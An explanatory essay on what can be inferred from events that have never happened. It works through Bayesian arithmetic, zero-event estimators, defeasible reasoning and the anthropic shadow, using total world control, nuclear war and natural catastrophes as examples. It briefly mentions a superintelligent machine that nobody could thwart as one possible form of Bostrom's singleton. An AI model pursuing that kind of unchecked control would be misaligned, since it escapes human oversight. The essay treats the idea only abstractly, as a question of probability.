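# Reasoning about extreme situations that have never been observed

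## What is an argument from the lack of a precedent?

An argument from the lack of a precedent draws a conclusion from the fact that something has never happened. Such arguments come up, for example, when people ask how a single person would behave with total and secure control of the world. Some people expect cruelty, because powerful people have so often been cruel, and others expect that a ruler with nothing left to fear would grow kinder. They also disagree about whether history is relevant, since no ruler has ever held that kind of power.

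A precedent here is a recorded case of the same kind as the one in question. There is no precedent for a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons, for the first human dose of a new drug, or for a flood larger than any on record. The question of what we can infer from a missing precedent belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and evidence.

### Total control

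An agent has total control when no rival or subject can check, threaten or remove its power. The nearest term in the literature is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

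The definition is wide and could include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A world dictatorship in which one person has total control and cannot lose is a much narrower case.

No past ruler had the power to prevent every threat. Bostrom lists what can happen to a badly run state while other states exist. A competitor may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, foreign technology may spread to it, and the sight of better-run countries may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would protect anyone from a bad singleton. Past rulers also had enemies at home. Caligula governed the Roman Empire, and officers of his own guard killed him in the year 41. No past ruler governed the whole world either, and by Bostrom's definition even a government of all the Earth would not be a singleton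 if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Bostrom uses history to argue that a singleton will probably form one day. People have lived in bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now they also have international bodies. He extrapolates that trend to a singleton. A sceptic could look at the same few thousand years and conclude that no singleton will ever form because none has formed so far.

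### Three arguments that start from the same fact

"This has never happened" can lead to at least three conclusions, and people often run them together.

- It has never happened, so it will not happen. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so they never will.
- It has never happened, so past evidence does not apply. No past ruler was safe from overthrow, so the cruelty of past rulers is no guide to a ruler who is safe.
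- It has never happened, so nobody can say anything about it. No human being has taken this drug, so any statement about what it will do to one is a guess.

Anyone who argues that nuclear war will not come because it has not come yet is treating the past decades as good evidence about the next ones. Nobody can consistently combine this argument with the claim that the same record does not apply to the future, because the absence of nuclear war is part of that record. In conversation, though, it is easy to switch between the two.

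The claim that nobody can say anything about an unprecedented situation needs the most support, because it is true only if past cases are irrelevant and there is no other evidence. With a new drug there usually is other evidence, since chemists know the structure of the molecule and toxicologists have already given it to animals.

### Why the record is empty

How much we can learn from an empty record depends on why it is empty. Suppose a dam has stood through eighty spring floods without overflowing. Each flood was a chance for it to overflow, and a series of chances in which the event never happened is called a zero-event record.

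Physicists in Chicago started the first artificial nuclear reactor in December 1942. Before then, no such reactor had ever melted down, but the physicists could learn nothing from this about the safety of reactors, because none had ever run.

An event can also be missing from the record because nobody was there to record it. A tsunami may have flooded a coast five hundred years ago, but local written records go back only two hundred years. In the worst case, the event kills the people who would have reported it.

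How to classify total control of the world depends on the exact claim. If the claim is that someone will one day obtain it, history offers some relevant cases, because many conquerors wanted to rule everything they knew of and all of them failed. But it is debatable how many of them had a real chance, since none had the means to watch and hold a whole planet. If the claim is about how a person would behave once in total control, there are no relevant cases, as with reactors before 1942. Nobody has ever had total control, so nobody has used it either to oppress the world or to treat it well.

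### The terms, with one example

We can state these differences exactly with a few terms from probability theory. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the spillway gate of a dam has a certain fault, and that 20 of the 100 similar gates made by the same firm had it. Those 100 gates are her reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency she applies to a new case. Her prior, the probability of the claim before she looks at this particular gate, is therefore 20%.

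She then opens the gate, and it does not jam. Faulty gates jam six times in ten and sound gates one time in ten, so a smooth opening has a probability of 0.4 if the gate is faulty and 0.9 if it is sound. The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, about 0.44. To get the posterior, the probability after the observation, she multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

(20 / 80) × (0.4 / 0.9) = 1 / 9

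Odds of 1 to 9 are a probability of 10%. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 such gates, 8 faulty ones and 72 sound ones would open smoothly, so 8 of the 80 gates that open smoothly, or 10%, would be faulty.

If nobody has ever tried to open the gate, "This gate has never jammed" is still true, but it would be true whether the gate was faulty or sound. Both probabilities are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 20%. The same is true if people have tried the gate many times but she relies on the logbook of a keeper who never records jams, because the logbook would be empty either way. If someone tries the gate once and she learns the result only from a keeper who records half of all jams, an empty logbook is weaker evidence than seeing the gate open, but it still lowers her estimate from 20% to about 16%.

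The prior is the least certain part of the calculation because it depends on which gates she uses for comparison. If she had looked at gates of the same age instead of gates from the same maker, she might have found the fault in 5 out of 100, and after the smooth opening she would have put the chance of a fault at about 2%. This problem is much worse for total control. Nobody has ever held it, and the closest comparison groups, such as absolute monarchs, modern dictators or founders whom no shareholder can outvote, may well give different frequencies.

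### Undercutting a reason and supporting the opposite

Reasoning of this sort is defeasible, which means that new information can oblige someone to give up the conclusion while every premise stays true. The American philosopher John Pollock worked out how this happens and explained it in *Defeasible Reasoning* with an example about swans. Someone has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells him that not all swans are white. This gives him a reason to believe the opposite of his conclusion, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater.

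Simon, whom the listener knows to be reliable, then tells him that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has said nothing about swans, and Herbert may still be right by luck, but the listener can no longer treat Herbert's statement as a reason to believe anything about their colour. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater, or in plainer terms an undercutting reason. Because Herbert's statement no longer counts against it, the earlier argument from the observed white swans is good again.

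The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* has an example that is closer to an unprecedented situation. An observer sees an object that looks red and presumes that it is red, then learns that all the light around him is red. His surroundings are abnormal in a way that matters, because a white object would look red there too. The object may still be red, but its look is no longer evidence that it is, since the likelihood ratio has gone to 1.

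The argument that no past ruler was secure, if it works, works like the red light. If fear of being overthrown made past rulers cruel, their cruelty is poor evidence about how a ruler without that fear would behave. It doesn't follow that he would be kind. That conclusion needs a further reason, such as good evidence that people treat others better once they feel safe, and that evidence has to hold up by itself. In the dam example, if the engineer discovers that she opened the wrong gate, her probability of a fault goes back up from 10% to 20%, but no higher, because opening the wrong gate is no sign that the right one is broken.

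An undercutting reason needs support. Simon's remark counts because Simon is reliable. A new red light in a room affects how an object's colour looks, but a new carpet doesn't. So pointing out that total control would be a new situation isn't enough to set history aside. Anyone who wants to do that has to name the difference and give some reason to think that it would change how a ruler behaves.

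### Every case is new in some respect

A more basic reason why novelty alone settles so little comes from an argument that the Scottish philosopher David Hume published in 1739. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs it with Hume's example of bread. All the bread that people have eaten has nourished them, so they infer that the next loaf will too. In doing so, they assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle.

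Hume asked what could justify assuming that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone cannot, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot either, because an argument from past experience to the future would be circular, since it already relies on that assumption. In response, Kant held that experience itself is possible only through concepts such as causation. Other philosophers try to show by reasoning alone that the conclusions of induction are at least probable, and some accept that Hume was right.

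Nothing guarantees that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. An argument from the lack of a precedent has to account for how widely this problem applies, since even tomorrow's loaf of bread is an unobserved case. Someone who refuses to say anything about total control because there is no such guarantee has to explain why he still expects the loaf to be safe to eat. If he answers that it will be very like today's, he has accepted that being unprecedented is a matter of degree.

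In *Of Miracles*, Hume writes that in matters of fact there are "all imaginable degrees of assurance", and that a wise man fits his belief to the evidence. His example is an Indian prince who had never seen frost and refused to believe the first reports of it. *David Hume and Miracles*, a textbook chapter, explains that the prince had to weigh something he had never experienced, water turning solid, against something he had, travellers telling tall stories to impress him. Hume concludes that the prince "reasoned justly", even though the reports were true.

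In a note to the passage, Hume distinguishes between conditions people have observed and conditions they haven't. The people of Sumatra have always seen their rivers flow, so they would be right to find it extraordinary if one froze. But they have never seen water in a Russian winter, so they cannot be sure what it does there. Their observations make them nearly certain about their own rivers but give them very little evidence about Russian ones. They can reasonably argue "it has never happened, so it will not happen" about a river in Sumatra, but if the river is in Russia, it is reasonable to object that "past evidence does not apply."

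*The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998) records that early critics objected that, on Hume's theory, nobody could ever infer a novel fact. Hume does grant in his note that a person can sometimes conjecture by analogy what will happen in an unknown situation, as the Sumatrans might about Russian rivers, but he says this is only conjecture.

His own example shows how badly an analogy can fail. Cooling water turns from liquid to hard "in a moment" at the freezing point, without gradually thickening first, and a prince who had felt it on cooler and cooler mornings would have expected only colder water. Much of the disagreement about total control is over whether a ruler's behaviour would change in the same sudden way. The safest rulers on record are some guide to a perfectly safe one if behaviour shifts gradually as threats fall away, but not if it changes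 all at once when the last threat is gone.

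## What does it show that something has never happened?

People who object to drawing conclusions from a lack of observations often say that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." The astronomer Carl Sagan applied this slogan to intelligent life on other planets, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, applied it in 2002 to weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

The slogan is older than either of them. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to a quarrel among Victorian geologists about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. One writer denied that a glacier had carried them there, because he could find no moraine, the bank of rubble that a glacier leaves at its front. Thomas Sheppard answered him in 1895 with the slogan, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell rejected a rival theory,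 that the sea had once covered the land, because the sea would have left traces in many places and geologists had found hardly any. His argument contradicted his own slogan, but it was sound if he was right about the traces.

### Why a failed search is evidence

Taken literally, the slogan is false, and the proof is short. Let H be a claim and E an observation that would count in its favour, and write P(H | E) for the probability of H once someone has seen E. Before anyone looks, the probability of H has to be the average of the two values it may have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

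P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

An average cannot be lower than both of the numbers that go into it. So if seeing E would raise the probability of H, failing to see E must lower it. Rearranging the equation gives the size of the drop:

P(H) − P(H | not E) = [P(H | E) − P(H)] × P(E) / P(not E)

If E does not occur, the probability of the claim falls by the amount E would have raised it, multiplied by the odds of E occurring. Suppose a claim stands at 50% and E would raise it to 90%, a rise of 40 points. If E had a 10% chance of occurring, the odds were 1 to 9, so its absence lowers the claim by 4.4 points, to about 46%. If E had a 50% chance, the odds were even, so its absence lowers the claim by the full 40 points, to 10%.

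Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, proves the same result and sets out when it applies. ("Bayesian" is the usual name for reasoning from a prior to a posterior in this way.) One of his examples is about whether a bear has been near a cabin in the snow. Suppose the chance of a visit is 30% before anyone looks, a bear would leave visible tracks nine times in ten, and nothing else makes such tracks. If there are no tracks, the chance of a visit falls to about 4%. If heavy snowfall means that tracks would still be visible only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 28%.

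The proof makes three assumptions. First, the claim has to be uncertain at the start, since no observation can move a probability of 0 or 100%. (Stephens leaves out the case of 0.) Second, tracks have to be more likely if a bear came than if none did. Third, the person judging has to use everything she knows. If she shares the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, she would see clean snow whether or not a bear had come, so her estimate should stay at 30%.

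A lack of observations is evidence that something doesn't happen only if someone has looked for it. Stephens writes that if nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, the lack of reports is not even slight evidence that it has none.

He grants that Sagan and Rumsfeld may have meant only that nobody can deduce an absence from a lack of evidence. That is true, but the lack of evidence may still make the thing less likely. He also thinks the slogan is popular partly because of drug trials. A badly designed trial may find no difference between a drug and a placebo even when there is one, so it would be a mistake to report it as evidence that the two are the same. By the formula above, a small trial that was unlikely to detect a difference should barely change anyone's estimate when it detects none.

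### Fossils, and how much an absence counts

The philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils to test the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", in an example that Strevens (2008) discusses in *Objective Evidence and Absence*. An expedition looks for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species, which may or may not have a common ancestor. It is more likely to find one if they do. Finding one would therefore support common ancestry, and finding none must count against it. Sober concludes that the slogan cannot be literally true. He thinks the charitable reading is that an absence is usually very weak evidence, because a dig would probably fail even if the species had a common ancestor.

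Strevens finds this reading odd because it means that statisticians print a sentence they know to be false on their T-shirts. He suggests that they mean *objective* evidence, whose strength scientists can agree on. Suppose the claim is the simpler one that the intermediate form once existed. If it never did, the dig is certain to find nothing. If it did, the chance of a find depends on how the animal lived, whether any specimen fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place. One palaeontologist might put that chance at 1% and another at 60%. If both were initially 50% confident that the animal existed, finding nothing would lower the first's confidence to just under 50% and the second's to 29%. Finding the fossil would have convinced both, because there would be no fossil to find if the animal had never existed.

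The same asymmetry holds for common ancestry itself. When a fossil is found, the disputed chances of fossilisation and discovery appear on both sides of the likelihood ratio and cancel out, but they do not cancel when the search finds nothing. Scientists will then agree that finding nothing counts against common ancestry, but not on how much. Strevens argues that agreement on the direction alone is worthless to them, because they could not tell whether the form probably never existed or whether they had hardly begun to look.

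On this reading, failed searches would never be scientific evidence against a thing's existence unless they had covered every place where it could be. Strevens calls this "rather extreme" and says that he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it. The reading does look too strict. If a hundred separate expeditions fail, even the palaeontologist who gave each of them a 1% chance should lower her probability that the animal existed from 50% to about 27%, and her colleague should be almost certain that it never did. They still disagree about the number, but both now think that the animal probably never lived. Strevens has shown that one or a few failed searches can leave two competent people with very different probabilities.

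Geologists disagree by billions of years about when the plates of the Earth's crust began to move. Blueschist, a rock thought to form only where one plate slides under another, is missing from rocks more than about a billion years old. Some geologists infer that the plates were not yet moving in the modern way, while others reply that erosion or a hotter Earth destroyed the older blueschist. Few traces survive from so long ago, so on Sober's account the gap should count for very little. Brewer thinks geologists are still right to treat it as evidence, because doing so makes them investigate how such rocks form and survive. This is a good reason to adopt a working assumption, but not to think it more probable before the investigations have found something.

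### Ghosts, drugs and timetables

Logic textbooks describe a related fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Their stock example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet it can be reasonable to say that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, the psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments and that others of the same form are good. In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) attributed the ghost argument's weakness to our poor means of detecting ghosts and to the low prior probability that most people assign to ghosts existing.

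Their account also explains why a positive result is usually more persuasive than a negative one. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and a test flags 70% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of safe ones. A flagged drug then has a 93% chance of being toxic, but a cleared drug has only a 76% chance of being safe, because the test misses 30% of toxic drugs.

People seem to reason along these lines. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University rate short arguments from 0 to 10. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.6 and those from an unreliable one 3.2. The difference between positive and negative arguments was much smaller, with averages of 4.5 and 4.3. These ratings don't establish that people judge well, which has to be checked against the probability calculation.

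The same paper discusses how complete a record has to be before a gap in it counts as evidence. The technical term for this completeness is epistemic closure, and it comes in degrees. If a railway timetable does not list Hatfield among a train's stops, a passenger can infer that the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. The record may be less complete when the organiser of an office picnic reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming." This is no reason to expect Smith if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has replied, he is coming. Between these extremes, confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies.

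We can be confident that no one has ever ruled the whole planet, because such a ruler could not have escaped notice. The historical record is a less reliable guide to how near anyone came, or how many people had a serious plan to do it.

### When nobody can find an argument

In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove that failing to find a good argument for a hypothesis H lowers the probability of H under certain conditions. The person looking must be unsure how many good arguments for H exist. The more there are, the more probable H must be and the less likely she must be to have missed them all. Once she knows how many there are, her failure to find one must have no further bearing on H.

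Suppose there is either one good argument for H or none, with equal chances. H has a probability of 60% if the argument exists and 20% if it doesn't, which makes 40% overall. A careful search would find the argument half the time if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the argument exists falls from one half to one third, and the probability of H falls from 40% to 33%.

But the same reasoning also works against the opposite of H. Someone who has found no good argument that God exists may also have found no good argument that God does not. Eva and Hartmann accept that this severely restricts the method, and that anyone who counts only one side is ignoring relevant evidence. They allow that there may be cases in which only one side needs arguments. The philosopher N. R. Hanson thought this was true of claims that something exists, since nobody expects a separate proof that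 there are no green goblins.

A critic may point out that nobody has given a good argument that a ruler with total control would be kind. Before concluding that the ruler would be cruel, the critic has to search equally hard for arguments on both sides and see how good the arguments for cruelty are.

### Putting a number on a clean record

When an event has had many chances to happen and never has, statisticians can put an upper limit on how often it could happen. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback discuss dyes that radiologists inject before a scan. An older dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Radiologists have given a new one to 167 patients, and none has had the reaction.

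Let p be the chance of a reaction in each patient. If the patients are independent, the chance that n of them in a row have no reaction is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the new dye it gives 3/167, or 1.8%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a record with no events would have been less than one in twenty. The figure is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the rate. Here it is twelve times the known rate of the old dye, but the record contains no evidence that the new dye is worse.

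For an estimate we need a prior. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, and the result, his rule of succession, can be had without calculus. Mark p as a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each trial drops another random point on the line, and the event occurs if that point lands to the left of p. After n trials without the event, p is the leftmost of n + 1 points. The event occurs at the next trial only if the new point lands to the left of all of them. There are now n + 2 points, each equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance is

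1 / (n + 2)

Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, recommend this formula to engineers. Their paper starts from a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain pipeline joints "absolute" because none had ever failed. They also reject the cautious practice of assuming one failure when there were none, since it treats a clean record the same as a record with one real failure. Their case for Laplace's prior is less convincing. They show that it gives the best results on average, but that average gives equal weight to all failure rates from 0 to 100%, and nobody thinks a pipeline joint might fail 70% of the time.

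A common alternative to Laplace's prior is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1. Both priors belong to a family with two parameters, a and b, which act as if a events had already been seen in a + b trials. After n further trials without an event, the estimate is a / (a + b + n). Laplace's prior sets a and b to 1, while the Jeffreys prior sets them to 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.5 / (n + 1).

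Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object that Laplace's prior pulls the estimate for a rare event towards 50%, the average of all values between 0 and 1. After n trials without the event, they prefer an estimate of 1 / (2.5n), which they derive by considering how likely the event is to be absent from another n trials.

Nobody has attacked anyone with a nuclear weapon since August 1945, which by 2026 made 81 years. Taking each year as a trial, the formulas give these yearly risks:

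| Method | Formula | Result for n = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 / n | 0% |
| Quigley and Revie | 1 / (2.5n) | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 / (n + 1) | 0.6% |
| Laplace's rule of succession | 1 / (n + 2) | 1.2% |
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 3 / n | 3.7% |

None of these methods uses any information about nuclear weapons, so they would give the same figures for a bridge that had stood for 81 years. Even so, the record is evidence against high estimates of the risk. If the risk had been a steady 10% a year, the world would have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of coming through those 81 years.

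### Years, months and a short record

The choice of unit hardly matters for a record of 81 years. Laplace's rule gives a probability of about 1.2% that the event will happen in the coming year, whether we count the record in years or months.

After a single quiet year, counting in months instead of years changes the estimate a great deal, even though the evidence is the same. If we count in years, n is 1, and the rule gives a 1/3, or 33%, chance of the event in the next year. If we count in months, n is 12, and p is the leftmost of 13 points. The chance that the next 12 months pass without the event is the chance that p is still the leftmost after 12 more points land, which is 13/25. That leaves a 12/25, or 48%, chance of at least one event in the year.

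The difference comes from the prior. Before any trials, Laplace's rule gives the event a 50% chance of occurring in the first unit of time. The chance that it occurs in the first year is therefore 50% if the unit is a year, but 92% if the unit is a month. Someone who changes the unit also changes her prior, probably without noticing.

The rule of three uses no prior and avoids this problem, but it is no more useful for a short record. After one year without the event, the exact calculation behind the rule gives an upper limit of 95% on the annual probability, whether one counts in days, months or years.

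### Using what is already known

Winkler and colleagues conclude that when an event has never been observed, people should put what they know about it into the prior. They distrust "noninformative" priors, such as those of Laplace and Jeffreys, which are meant to add no opinion to the data. In such cases these priors give quite different answers, so none of them can be neutral. Each also gives even odds that p, the event's probability, is above 50%, which is absurd for a reaction to a dye.

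An alternative analysis starts from the old dye. It sets the expected reaction rate for the new dye at 0.15% and allows a 5% chance that the true rate is more than five times that. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk for the next patient is 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.11%, compared with the limit of 1.8% from the rule of three.

They also show that a cautious estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first child to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gives a false alarm, and it had not yet given one. If the false alarm rate was zero, she certainly had the disorder. If the rate was 3/13,000, the "conservative" upper limit, her chance was below 2%. The high limit made her result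 look like a probable false alarm, so a parent or doctor who relied on it could have been dangerously reassured. A prior based on medical advice put her chance at about 5%.

The same method works for nuclear attack. At the start of the record, three people might put the risk for the first year at 50%, 10% and 2%, as if they had seen one attack in 2, 10 and 50 years respectively. After one quiet year, their estimates are 33%, 9% and 2%. After 81 quiet years, they are 1.2%, 1.1% and 0.8%. With a long record, their first estimates hardly matter, provided that the years are the kind of trial the formula requires.

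### The turkey

All these formulas assume that the risk is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. The standard warning about these assumptions is a story that Bertrand Russell told about a chicken and Nassim Taleb later told about a turkey. A farmer feeds a turkey every day for 1,000 days, and each day adds to the evidence that he is a friend. On the evening before the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving, Laplace's rule puts the chance of slaughter the next day at 0.1%, lower than on any previous day.

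The turkey's risk of being killed varied from day to day, because the farmer planned to slaughter it on a particular date. The days were also not independent tests of his intentions, since every meal was part of the same plan. For both reasons, counting more days would not have helped. Someone reasoning on the turkey's behalf should have asked what happened to the farm's turkeys in earlier years.

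The 81 years without a nuclear attack since 1945 have some limits as evidence about the risk of one. Over that time, the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine, and the weapons, alliances and warning systems have all changed. Counting the years also leaves out the times an attack nearly happened.

Dependence between trials is harder to see. Suppose the risk depends mainly on how the great powers deal with one another, and there have been two such arrangements since 1945, the Cold War and what followed it. The record then contains only two trials. At the 95% level used for the rule of three, two arrangements without a nuclear attack are compatible with up to 78% of all such arrangements ending in one. Whether the record contains 81 trials or two is a question about politics that can't be answered with a formula.

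### Two questions about total control

The failures of past conquerors are some evidence about whether anyone will ever obtain total control. Suppose there were twenty serious attempts. If each had a one in five chance of succeeding, the chance that all twenty would fail is about 1%. So the failures are strong evidence that total control was very hard to achieve under the conditions of the time. For a twenty-first attempt under the same conditions, Laplace's rule gives about a 5% chance of success, and the upper limit is 14%.

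Those attempts failed for reasons that may not last. Orders travelled at the speed of a horse or a ship, an army large enough to hold an empire was large enough to overthrow the emperor, and whole continents were missing from conquerors' maps. Suppose the claim is instead that a ruler who could watch every inhabitant and strike anywhere would have a one-in-five chance of success. Twenty failures by people who could do neither are about as probable if this claim is true as if it is false, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. If only some of the old obstacles disappear, the past failures still provide some evidence about a new attempt's chances.

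One could express this by counting each old attempt as a tenth of a new one. Then n is 2 instead of 20, and Laplace's rule gives 25%. That figure shouldn't be used as a forecast, because most of it comes from the prior of 50%. The calculation shows how little a discounted record can move the prior. The size of the discount matters more than the formula, and it has to be based on an explanation of why the earlier attempts failed.

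How a person would behave once in total control is a separate question, and there have been no trials of it. With n at 0, the observed frequency is 0/0, which is undefined. The rule of three (3/n) is also undefined, and the exact upper limit it approximates is 100%. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys version both give 50%. An informative prior of 3% stays at 3%.

The 50% comes from how someone chose to set up the question, so it isn't a finding about cruelty. Laplace's rule gives that chance when the only options are cruel and not cruel. If we instead divide the possibilities into cruel, kind and indifferent, and treat them alike, the chance of cruelty is one third. The choice between years and months affects the answer in the same way.

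People often let the evidence on one of these questions leak into the other. They argue, for example, that fears about an all-powerful tyrant are exaggerated because nobody has ever come near such power. Multiplication keeps the two apart:

P(someone gains total control and is cruel) = P(someone gains it) × P(cruel, if someone gains it)

If the two factors are 2% and 60%, their product is 1.2%. New evidence that total control is harder to get than we thought might reduce the 2% to 1%, and the product to 0.6%. That is a good reason to worry less overall, but the 60% stays the same. Similarly, 81 years without a nuclear attack are evidence about how likely an attack is, but not about whether a war between two nuclear powers would stop after the first bomb.

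A record of failures could affect the 60% only indirectly. If total control is extremely hard to win, perhaps only an exceptionally ruthless person would win it, which would make a cruel holder more likely. Supporting this argument would require evidence about what kind of people succeed in seizing power, which a count of failed attempts does not provide.

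## Can we trust a record that only survivors could keep?

So far we have assumed that if the event had happened, someone would have been there to count it. But if an asteroid had killed all life on Earth a million years ago, there would be no geologists today to find the crater. So geologists on any planet will find no such impact in its past, whether such impacts are rare or common.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from past frequencies systematically underestimate catastrophes that leave no observers. This would be an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to see them. The title refers to the histories that nobody could observe ("anthropic" here means "to do with observers"). If the paper is right, a long record without disasters is weakest as evidence against the ones we most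 want to rule out.

### Ćirković's model

The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already made the argument with a small model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). He considers an eruption like that of the Sumatran volcano Toba about 74,000 years ago, which, on one speculative hypothesis, reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Let P be the chance that such an eruption occurs in some stretch of the past, and Q the chance that humans survive it.

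He sets P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. On the other 500 it stays quiet. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and only 50 of these have an eruption in their past. In symbols:

P(eruption | survivors) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

Survivors find an eruption in their past about 9% of the time, although the true chance was 50%. If they took the 9% as their estimate, they would understate the risk by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events. When Q, the chance of surviving the eruption, is 0.01, the factor is about fifty, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković concludes that past records are useless for predicting catastrophes that nobody could survive.

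The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear what a survivor should conclude from it.

### The age of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence free of this bias. They write that our being alive does not seem to rule out a catastrophe that typically sterilises a region of space every 10,000 years, since we could have been extremely lucky. They therefore considered objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The planets from Mercury to Neptune are all still there after 4.6 billion years, so anything that might turn a planet into a black hole must do so rarely.

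Astronomers cannot study vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, by looking for it elsewhere in the universe. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so no one could see it and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

If decay reaches a given region once every τ years on average, the chance that the region lasts t years is e^(−t/τ). Suppose τ is one billion years. If one planet forms four billion years later than another, its region must last four billion years longer for observers to appear, so the later planet is only e⁻⁴, or about 1/55, as likely to have them. Almost all observers would then live on planets that formed early. Since the Earth formed late, decay is probably not that frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom used an estimate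 of when habitable planets formed to rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They concluded that catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years.

The physicist Adrian Kent replied to the first version of their argument in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objecting that the date gives no information about the rate of catastrophes. An asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists. If planets take equally long to produce observers no matter when they form, early and late planets are exposed to the same danger for the same length of time, so frequent catastrophes destroy the same share of each. A late formation date is then equally probable whether catastrophes are frequent or rare, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The date is informative only if a catastrophe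 can also prevent planets from forming later, which asteroids, black holes and supernovae generally cannot do.

In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version, and they use the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent's objection defeats the general claim, but the bound on vacuum decay still holds if the estimates of planet formation are sound.

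### Survival is also evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no bias to avoid. He starts from the principle that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, so it doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence.

He imagines a long series of generations on Earth. A supervolcano has an unknown chance P of erupting before each generation, and each eruption has a known chance Q of sparing life. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, looks up how often eruptions have occurred. Thomas argues that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that P is close to the frequency he finds.

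Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption. As in Ćirković's example, life survives an eruption one time in ten. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and Jack wants to know which.

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | The low rate, 280 to 1 |
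| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 10% | The high rate, 3.9 to 1 |
| Both facts together | 0.054% | 3.9% | The low rate, 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. If eruptions are common, most survivors will have had an unusually quiet past, so they should expect to find only one eruption. If Jack considered only this row, he would favor the high rate. But the first row shows that if eruptions were common, he would almost certainly not be there at all.

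If Jack had never heard of the anthropic shadow, he would compare the probability of one eruption in eleven periods under each rate. It is 0.54% under the high rate and 39% under the low rate, which again favours the low rate by 72 to 1. The two effects cancel exactly because, once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, the chance that none was fatal depends only on Q, which he already knows.

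Thomas makes the same point with the example of a man who flips a coin to find out whether it is biased. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, so its silence suggests that there were few. But the man has counted the heads himself, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

Ćirković's figure of 5.5 therefore applies when we already know the true rate and want to compare it with what survivors will find. Jack instead knows what he has found and wants to work out the true rate. Thomas compares confusing these two problems to base-rate neglect, such as interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

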